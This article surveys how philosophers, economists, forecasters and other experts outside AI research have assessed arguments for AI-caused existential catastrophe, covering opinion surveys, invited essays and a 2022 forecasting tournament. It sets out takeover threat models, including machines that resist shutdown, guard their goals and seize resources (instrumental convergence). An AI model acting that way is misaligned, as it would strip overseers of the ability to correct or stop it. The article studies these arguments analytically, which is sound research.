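# How Experts Outside AI Research Have Judged Arguments for AI Catastrophe

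## The arguments and the people asked to judge them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that machines more capable than people will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Stories about creations that turn on their makers are old, but the idea took shape as an argument, with premises that a reader can accept or reject, mostly between 1965 and 2014. Around 2008 its defenders were a small group, many of them attached to the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

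Few AI researchers engaged with the arguments. When Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a survey of the subject, he found no major works to cite and virtually no discussion in the technical literature. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) observed that the debate had gone on mainly in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops, and guessed that its speculative flavor had put academics off.

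The field came closest to giving a verdict in 2009, after the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about runaway machine improvement and about any large-scale loss of control. Their interim report contains no probability and hardly any argument for the skepticism, so an outsider could learn from it that the researchers were unworried, but not really why. Some panelists wanted more research just to define what they doubted. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and struck the panel as alarmist. He also recalled that about five years afterwards a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machines had begun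 to see and hear.

AI researchers were the obvious people to judge the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they had mostly not addressed it. Philosophers, economists, risk specialists and grantmakers therefore had to evaluate it themselves. The researchers' silence is hard to interpret because they may have examined the argument and found it poor, or they may never have examined it.

### The argument in five steps

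Versions of the argument differ, but most of them share these steps:

1. Human-level machines are possible.
2. Such machines could become far more capable than people, perhaps quickly.
3. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
4. Many different goals would give a capable machine a reason to seek resources and resist control.
5. The resulting loss could be total and permanent.

Step 1 needs a definition of "human-level". In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They wanted a term for their survey question that people would not associate with a particular movement or slogan. The definition covers only behavior, so a person can accept step 1 and still deny that machines could ever be conscious.

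The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind step 2 in 1965. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a successor better than itself, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion"; later writers also call it the singularity or a fast takeoff. The end point is superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.

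Step 2 contains two claims, one about how far the process goes and one about how fast. Yudkowsky argued for the first by saying that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human, so the top of the human range is not a natural stopping place. The claim about speed is more doubtful. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, cites chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. Chalmers, who recast the argument as formal premises, let "soon" mean decades.

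In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named step 3 the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could be extremely skilled in this sense and have no aim except to count the grains of sand on an island or compute digits of pi. Bostrom granted that there may be moral facts that would move any fully rational being to act well, but he replied that a machine could be a superb planner without being rational in that richer sense. The thesis is about which goals are possible and leaves open which ones engineers will actually produce, though Bostrom thought a machine devoted to computing pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values.

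For step 4, Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers counteract those tendencies. Bostrom generalized the point as "instrumental convergence". Whatever its task, a machine cannot finish it if someone switches it off, and is less likely to finish it if someone rewrites its goal or it runs short of energy. Even a modest goal may not prevent these tendencies. Bostrom imagined a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check the count forever, since each check slightly raises the chance that the job is done.

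He also acknowledged that a machine may have no reason to expand if it has equally powerful rivals or if new resources are hard to get. In some situations, a machine can best reach its goal by cooperating with people. That cooperation would last only as long as the situation did, so advocates of the argument are not much reassured when a machine that is still weak behaves well.

Steps 3 and 4 lead to disaster only if the designers also fail to give the machine safe goals. Yudkowsky thought the danger was that researchers would assemble working pieces without understanding the whole and wrongly believe the result would be friendly. GiveWell's reason for concern in 2015 was that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring appropriate goals. Someone who trusts future engineers to set safe goals can accept everything else on the list and still expect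 things to go well.

Step 5 rests on the idea of existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) listed four kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature future that is dismally and irreparably flawed, and a good future that later comes to ruin. A machine takeover that left some people alive could still qualify. Permanence matters because people usually make technology safe by trial and error, and after an error of this sort they could not try again. In Bostrom's view, humanity's long record of surviving natural hazards is little evidence that it will survive new, man-made ones.

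These pieces accumulated over half a century. Good supplied the first two steps and hinted at the rest. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But he also thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. The Singularity Institute also began with the aim of building safe advanced AI and turned to the dangers only later, according to Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Yudkowsky's draft became a chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in an academic volume on global catastrophes. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then assembled the whole case at length, and most later critics answer that version.

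### Who counts as an outside expert

An outside expert is someone trained in philosophy, economics, risk analysis, forecasting, policy or grantmaking whose main work is not building AI. There is a decent case for consulting such people, because AI researchers have no special training in some of the questions the arguments raise. How soon a machine might match a person is partly a technical matter, but philosophers have worked for centuries on whether intelligence brings good values with it, and how fast a self-improving technology could spread is also a question for economists.

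The line between experts inside and outside AI research is blurred. Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky online in late 2008 about whether machines could improve themselves as fast as step 2 suggests, is mainly an economist but has also worked on AI. His George Mason University faculty page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and his BenBella Books biography, *Robin Hanson*, includes artificial intelligence among his subjects in those years.

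Müller and Bostrom polled people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. This poll is harder to classify because its respondents cannot be separated into AI researchers and outsiders, so their average answer does not represent either group. Going by the list of speakers, AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* described them as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others. Müller and Bostrom called them mostly theory-minded people who did no technical work and were often critical of claims that progress would be easy.

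Meeting the definition does not make someone neutral, either. Bostrom, a philosopher, meets it, but he is one of the argument's main authors. Because he is an advocate, readers should weigh his estimates differently from those of someone with no previous involvement in the subject.

### Three questions

Outsiders who judged the arguments were often answering different questions: whether the scenario is possible, how probable it is, or whether anyone should act on it now. An answer to one may not settle the others, but people on both sides have treated it as if it did. For example, a skeptic might show that a takeover is unlikely and conclude that nobody should study it, while an enthusiast might show that it is conceivable and conclude that it deserves money.

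The AAAI panel separated the likelihood of radical outcomes from the value of preparing for them more clearly than its reputation suggests. It thought such outcomes unlikely but still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", but he argued that even a small chance would justify thinking about the consequences, given how large they might be. GiveWell found it reasonable to argue that the risks might not materialize, but when it looked for sophisticated arguments that they were not worth preparing for, it found those largely unconvincing.

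Deciding whether to act also depends on questions that aren't about AI, such as whether early work would help and what else the money or attention could go to. Two people who agree on the probability of catastrophe may therefore still disagree about whether to fund work on preventing it.

### What a probability means here

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but nobody can do that for step 5. Yudkowsky noted that AI catastrophe has no actuarial statistics of the kind that exist for asteroid strikes. A probability in this debate is a degree of belief, or credence, which is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly someone expects an event given the evidence. Bostrom defines it more strictly as the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should have on the evidence now available. In his example, a cave is risky for you if you cannot tell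 whether a hungry lion lives there, even if the cave is in fact empty. He added, correctly, that a risk is not negligible just because it is hard to quantify, but the difficulty is also not evidence that the risk is large.

The two definitions differ. A survey records the credences people have, which may not be close to what a reasonable observer should think.

Bostrom also pointed out that an estimate can itself be wrong, and that when the estimate is very small, the chance of error may matter more than the estimate. Suppose an analysis puts a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the disaster has a one in a hundred chance. The possibility of a mistake then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original figure. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe should worry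 about this too, since a long argument can go wrong in many places.

The other distinction is between conditional and unconditional estimates. A conditional estimate gives the probability of an event assuming that something else happens. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The average share for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" was 18%, which is conditional on HLMI existing. Someone who accepts that figure and sees no AI catastrophe without HLMI would put the unconditional probability at 9% if they think HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, or about 16% if they are 90% sure it will. Respondents assumed only that HLMI would exist, so their answers already included any doubts about whether it would lead to superintelligence.

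The same multiplication runs through the whole argument. Turn each step into a prediction, so that step 3, for example, becomes "the machine will in fact have bad goals", and the probability of the full scenario is

P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3) × P(5, given 1 to 4).

If all five factors are 0.8, their product is about 0.33. If they are all 0.5, it is about 0.03, and if they are all 0.2, it is about 0.0003. People who differ moderately on each step can therefore end up a thousandfold apart. The product also leaves out other routes to disaster. GiveWell thought that governments or others using advanced AI as a weapon or a tool of social control might matter as much as loss of control.

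Estimates also need a date, because the chance of a catastrophe before 2100 is different from the chance of one ever happening. A figure quoted without its date or the condition it depends on is close to useless.

### Chronology, 2007 to 2016

- November 2007: Omohundro posts *The Basic AI Drives*.
- July 2008: The Future of Humanity Institute holds a conference on global catastrophic risks and surveys the participants informally, as its page *Global Catastrophic Risks* records. The volume with Yudkowsky's chapter appears the same year.
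- Late 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate online.
- February 2009: The AAAI panel meets at Asilomar, California. Its interim report follows in August.
- 2010: Chalmers publishes his analysis of the singularity.
- 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate again, in person. The Thessaloniki conference takes place in October.
- 2012: Bostrom publishes *The Superintelligent Will*. Chalmers (2012), in *The singularity*, replies to 26 commentaries.
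- November 2012 to May 2013: Müller and Bostrom send out their questionnaire.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Machine learning researchers, other scientists and technology entrepreneurs sign an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. GiveWell publishes its overview in August.
- 2016: Müller and Bostrom's full survey paper appears. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, publishes an essay on how he has changed his mind.

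## Opinion surveys and invited statements

The Future of Humanity Institute brought together specialists in many kinds of disaster in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. Two of its researchers, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, gave participants an informal questionnaire. They asked for participants' best guesses at the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) reports the median answer to each question.

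| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

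The oddest result in the table is that the median estimate for AI is 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction. Extinction would include a billion deaths, so a consistent person's figure for extinction can't exceed their figure for a billion deaths, and for most disasters it is far lower. The median for extinction by nuclear war is a tenth of the median for a billion deaths, and for a natural pandemic it is a hundredth. Taken at face value, the AI figures suggest that the typical respondent thought an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, as step 5 of the argument implies.

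A less flattering reading is that respondents had not imagined a medium-sized AI disaster because the story they knew had only one ending. The medians cannot settle this, because they do not show that any one person gave the same answer twice. People also write down round numbers like 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

### Who was in the room

Advocates of taking AI risk seriously were a minority of the speakers at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008). The programme lists twenty talks after the opening keynote, and only Yudkowsky's had AI in its title. David Morrison and William Napier spoke on asteroid and comet impacts, Joseph Cirincione on nuclear war, John Oxford on the 1918 influenza, Ali Nouri on biological weapons, Peter Taylor on insurance and Dave Frame on climate change.

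Several speakers criticized predictions of doom. According to the conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), James Hughes compared modern hopes and fears about technology with religious expectations of the end of the world. Steve Rayner argued that contemporary talk of catastrophe follows the form of old prophecies, in which a superhuman force punishes people who do not reform. Frame noted that many informed commentators regretted descriptions of climate change as a threat to human existence, because they went far beyond established science.

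The speakers were not a group of believers in AI risk, and the asteroid specialists among them had no obvious motive to rate AI above their own subject. But Sandberg and Bostrom did not record who filled in the form, and people who spend a long weekend at a meeting on global catastrophes probably think such catastrophes are more likely than other people do.

The survey has other weaknesses, some of which its authors pointed out. They left blank answers out of the medians, although they conceded that a blank might have meant zero. Suppose 30 people answered a question and 20 left it blank. If the blanks were really zeros, the true median would fall between the fifth- and sixth-lowest of the 30 answers, which could be a tiny fraction of the published figure.

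They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a category a higher total probability when someone lists its members one by one. For example, a traveler's separate estimates for delays from weather, crew shortages and engine faults will usually add up to more than their single estimate for "a delay". The form listed superintelligent AI separately, but respondents had to write in climate disasters and asteroid impacts. This probably raised AI's figure relative to theirs.

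The paper reports neither how many people answered nor how many received the form. "Outside specialists put AI extinction at 5%" is therefore a fair summary of what an unknown number of people wrote on one occasion, but weak evidence of what outside specialists in general believe.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The AI researcher Donald Michie had put a similar question to computer scientists in 1972, when he polled 67 of them in Britain and the United States, all working in or close to machine intelligence. He published a brief account in 1973, which Müller and Bostrom reproduce. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many people answered this question, and some may have called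 a risk as low as 1% "substantial". Still, about half of those who answered were unwilling to dismiss the idea, which contrasts with the AAAI panel's later skepticism.

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to four groups: attendees of the Thessaloniki conference on the philosophy and theory of AI; attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with a broad, human-like range of abilities; members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence; and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, two of which were good.

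| Group | Replies | Mean for the two good outcomes | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 41% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 53% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 61% | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 60% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 52% | 18% |

The overall 18% depends heavily on who replied. Two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted. Weighting the other two groups by their size gives about 7%.

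Müller and Bostrom describe the gap as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. Those labels don't quite fit, because they also report that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Unlike the most-cited authors, those participants had attended a conference on building general machine intelligence and knew who was asking. The invitation also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence.

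The Thessaloniki group's 18% is more surprising, because many of its members doubted that AI would progress easily. The wording may explain it, because the question assumes HLMI exists. A philosopher who thinks HLMI is centuries away has to set that doubt aside to answer, and may then find the prospect quite alarming. The poll also had a smaller share of outsiders than its first group suggests, since 107 of the 170 respondents gave computer science as their discipline and only 20 gave philosophy.

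Some outsiders refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, who wrote that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time." If many skeptics felt the same, the published averages would be too high. Müller and Bostrom tried to check by pressing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, and three did. Those three did not, on the whole, expect HLMI later than the others in their groups. This is weak reassurance, because it rests on three people and the published comparison covers dates, not catastrophe. It also leaves out the 25 who ignored a second, personal appeal, whose views would matter most to anyone who doubts the averages.

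Some respondents seem to have answered hastily. When asked which research approaches would help to produce high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), about 18% ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only about 1% said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 10%.

### Why 18% and 5% do not conflict

The 18% and the Oxford survey's 5% are estimates of different things, so they don't show that Müller and Bostrom's respondents were more than three times as worried. The Oxford respondents estimated the chance that superintelligent AI would both exist and kill everyone before 2100. Müller and Bostrom's respondents assumed HLMI would exist and had no deadline. Their worst outcome, existential catastrophe, also covers more than extinction.

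The 18% is also a mean, while the 5% is a median. A few answers of 80% or 90% raise a mean but have little effect on a median.

Converting one figure into the other would require knowing how likely the Oxford respondents thought superintelligence was by 2100, which Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask. A respondent who gave a 5% chance of extinction from superintelligence and a 25% chance of superintelligence arriving was implying a 20% risk of extinction if it arrived, slightly above Müller and Bostrom's average for a broader outcome. If the same respondent thought superintelligence was 90% likely, the implied risk was less than 6%. The Oxford participants could therefore have been more worried than Müller and Bostrom's respondents or much less worried.

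### Later surveys of AI researchers

Later surveys, which mostly questioned AI researchers, provide a comparison and test how much a question's wording changes the answer. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers nearly the same outcome question, but defined HLMI more strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability given to an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome was 5%.

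The median was 5% again in 2022 and in October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the mean was higher, at 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. These means are the closest comparison with Müller and Bostrom's 18%. The 2023 mean is close to the answers of their Greek association and most-cited authors, and the 2022 mean falls between those and the answers of their two conference groups.

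Question wording strongly affected the forecasts. In 2016, AI Impacts asked some researchers directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and they gave it a median 10% chance within 20 years. Others were asked first about several occupations and then about the automation of all occupations, and they gave that a 0.01% chance, although the two events are nearly identical. In 2023, the forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for the automation of all occupations.

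The estimates of extinction had a smaller but similar flaw. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of several questions. The median chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. Among respondents asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Naming a vivid cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe, an effect similar to the unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom warned of.

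In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led these surveys, defends the 2023 result against the objection that worried people were more likely to reply. About 15% of the researchers she contacted took part. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

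This last point is good evidence that the result did not come from people who were already very worried about AI. It also means that much of the 5% comes from people who said they had discussed the subject a few times at most. Even AI researchers were often giving first impressions, and 55% of them attributed public concern about AI risk to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

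According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions because he thought many of them assumed the existential-risk perspective.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, share that objection and avoided probabilities. In mid-2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analyzed 4,260 responses, about 4%. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to talk of extinction, and it is one when the question is what researchers worry about most. It does not contradict the 5% figure, though, because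 a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already here.

The effect of who is surveyed is clearest when the question stays nearly the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, using a lightly edited version of the 2023 extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, and the edit may have made some difference. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, as the Oxford participants had in their way, and that probably explains most of the roughly tenfold gap.

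In the most recent poll of AI researchers, held on 1–9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The results are similar, but "catastrophe" is a looser word than "extinction", and even a random sample of 103 can miss the true share by nearly ten points in either direction. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 38% of the Cybernews respondents saw human misuse as the greatest danger of the next ten years, while 20% chose machines that pursue goals their designers did not intend.

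Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on a survey of a broader group of 272 experts by researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland. The experts saw a one in five chance of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm ..." within five years. This estimate is higher than the Oxford median of 10% for a million deaths by 2100, but it does not necessarily show greater alarm, because AI could meet the first half of the description by gaining a dangerous capability that never killed anyone.

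### Invited statements

Surveys record very few of the reasons behind their numbers. Between 2008 and 2015, magazine and website editors collected statements that contained mostly reasons and few numbers. *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineering association, published a special issue on the singularity in June 2008. In November 2014, Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman published essays by scientists and other intellectuals, posted "The Myth of AI", a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier followed by other people's comments. Nearly 200 people answered Brockman's annual question for the site in 2015, "What do you think about machines that think?"

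Some scholars from outside AI denied that superintelligence was coming in the foreseeable future. In *IEEE Spectrum*, the psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason at all to expect a singularity, and wrote that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely. In the same issue, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had written AI programs himself, doubted that a singularity would happen within the next couple of centuries, but thought that if it ever did, humans might well die out. A survey that asked him only for the chance of extinction by 2100 would have recorded a number near zero and missed his concern about what a singularity could do to humans.

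Others accepted that very capable machines might exist but denied that they would want to harm anyone. Pinker argued on Edge in 2014 and 2015 that people who fear a takeover are projecting the psychology of dominant human males onto machines, and that an intelligent system need not want power.

A third group feared machines with too little intelligence. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, commenting on Lanier's talk, was more afraid of machines making decisions they lacked the intelligence to make than of intelligent machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 2015 that people would hand authority to systems that did not understand what they were doing.

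The neuroscientist Sam Harris warned in 2015 that if a machine thought a million times faster than its builders, it could do 20,000 years of human intellectual work in a week. The physicist Max Tegmark called for safety research to begin at once, though he was not new to the question, having recently co-founded an organization to promote such research. Some contributors expected machines to overtake people and were not especially troubled. The economist Robin Hanson, writing in *IEEE Spectrum*, foresaw an economy that would double in months or less, and was mostly interested in wages and in who would own the machines. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2015 that machine thought would eventually far surpass anything organic brains had done.

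Counting these replies would reveal very little about what scholars in general believed. Editors chose the contributors, often for being famous or provocative, and Brockman drew on his own wide circle. Lanier had already called the fears a myth before his commentators wrote. In 2015 many contributors wrote about consciousness or the nature of thought and never addressed catastrophe, so their views on it are unknown. Pinker appears in all three collections and would be counted three times.

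The statements are better evidence about which objections thoughtful outsiders found natural, and a reader can test each objection against the step it is meant to refute, as GiveWell later did with the 2014 discussion. Pinker's point about motives is a good answer to stories of machines that resent their makers, but it is a weaker objection to step 4, in which a machine resists control only to finish its task. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who joined the 2014 discussion, similarly replied that the danger comes from goals that people specify badly and does not require malice. Pinker's premise that intelligence does not determine a system's goals is nearly the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Pinker took it as a reason to expect no trouble from those goals, while Bostrom took it as a reason to worry about what they would be.

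## Forecasting tournaments

Respondents to the surveys lost nothing by giving a bad estimate. Forecasting tournaments try to fix this. Participants give probabilities for events that will soon either happen or not, and the organizers score them. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

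Some people forecast much better than others over many questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied this in a series of government-funded tournaments, called the best forecasters superforecasters. They are generalists who earn the title through a record of accurate short-range forecasts, with no degree or job required. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), they make up about 1.5% of the people who volunteered to forecast.

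There is some reason to listen to superforecasters about the year 2100. They are used to putting numbers on uncertain things, and they have no career invested in AI being dangerous or safe. Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, adds that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. But most of the evidence for their skill comes from political and economic questions that closed within two years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the average question in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters was open for 214 days. Tetlock has also tested experts' forecasts up to 25 years ahead. On some kinds of question, the experts still did better than simple extrapolation from past frequencies, although they were much less accurate than over the first two years.

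Very small probabilities are also hard to check. A forecaster who often says 75% can see whether about three-quarters of those events happen, but someone who says "one in a million" would need millions of such forecasts to do the same. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

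### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tried a modified design in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, of whom 32 worked on AI, 15 studied long-run risks in general, 12 biological risks, 12 nuclear risks and 9 climate.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, on questions drawn from a list of 59. They then discussed their answers in online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with a specialist team, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. Team members did not have to agree, and each kept an individual forecast to the end, but each team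 wrote a summary of its main arguments. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process.

On questions that would resolve within a few years, the organizers could pay forecasters for accuracy. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations, to encourage people to share what they knew. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster also predicts what the other superforecasters and specialists will answer, and earns more for predicting well. The organizers hoped that if everyone else was trying to get the answer right, the best way to predict their answers would be to try to get it right too.

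Superforecasters did better than specialists at reciprocal scoring, but Hadshar reports that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting specialists. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may just know how the others think.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The median answers on AI were:

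| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI specialists' figure for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe several times more likely than extinction, whereas participants in the 2008 Oxford survey gave the same median for a billion deaths as for extinction. The teams' written arguments help explain the difference and show that these forecasters had considered disasters short of extinction. Doubters of extinction argued that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little from the great effort of hunting them down, and that people would fight back. Others replied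 that an AI might have many methods, such as engineered diseases or attacks on supply chains, and would need to succeed only once.

The superforecasters treated AI as a priority despite their low estimate of its risk. They gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of causing extinction and AI about five times that, though they thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) was more likely than an AI catastrophe. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various dangers, both superforecasters and specialists gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that both groups may have seen AI as underfunded.

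The superforecasters' low estimate came mainly from doubt about the later steps of the argument for AI catastrophe, not from an expectation that AI would stall. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI able to substitute fully for human labor, had arrived by 2070. Among superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among AI specialists, it rose from 2% to 6%.

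### How much the medians hide

Forecasts varied far more within each group than between the groups. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, collected the 163 forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 and converted them to annual rates. Converted back to probabilities by 2100, the lowest forecast above zero is about one in 100 billion and the highest is about 92%. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Grilo calls those answers unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely sure that something won't happen, and supposes that they meant "astronomically low". The superforecaster median of 0.38% is the middle of a very wide range and doesn't describe a shared view.

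Question format can also greatly change estimates of small probabilities. The institute asked a sample of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, and one in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Superforecasters and specialists have more practice with probabilities, so the format would probably affect their answers less, but nobody ran the same experiment on them during the tournament. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

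### The specialists outside AI

The 3% comes only from people who work on AI. The 33 nuclear, biological and climate specialists are outside experts in the strict sense, but the institute's headline comparison omits their AI forecasts because it compares superforecasters on each danger only with specialists in that danger. Their answers do count toward the totals for all causes combined, where the specialists' median by 2100 was 6% for extinction and 20% for a catastrophe, against 1% and 9% for superforecasters. These totals cannot be turned into an AI figure, and a separate AI median for each field would rest on about a dozen people.

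The nuclear specialists are a more useful comparison. They put extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI was nearly the same, even though estimating nuclear risk doesn't require accepting an argument about superintelligence. Much of the gap over AI may therefore have little to do with AI. Specialists could be better informed about the danger they work on, or they could have chosen the work because they already thought the danger was large. Both explanations are plausible, and the ratio is consistent with either. Karger also noted that people in the tournament who rated one risk high tended to rate others high.

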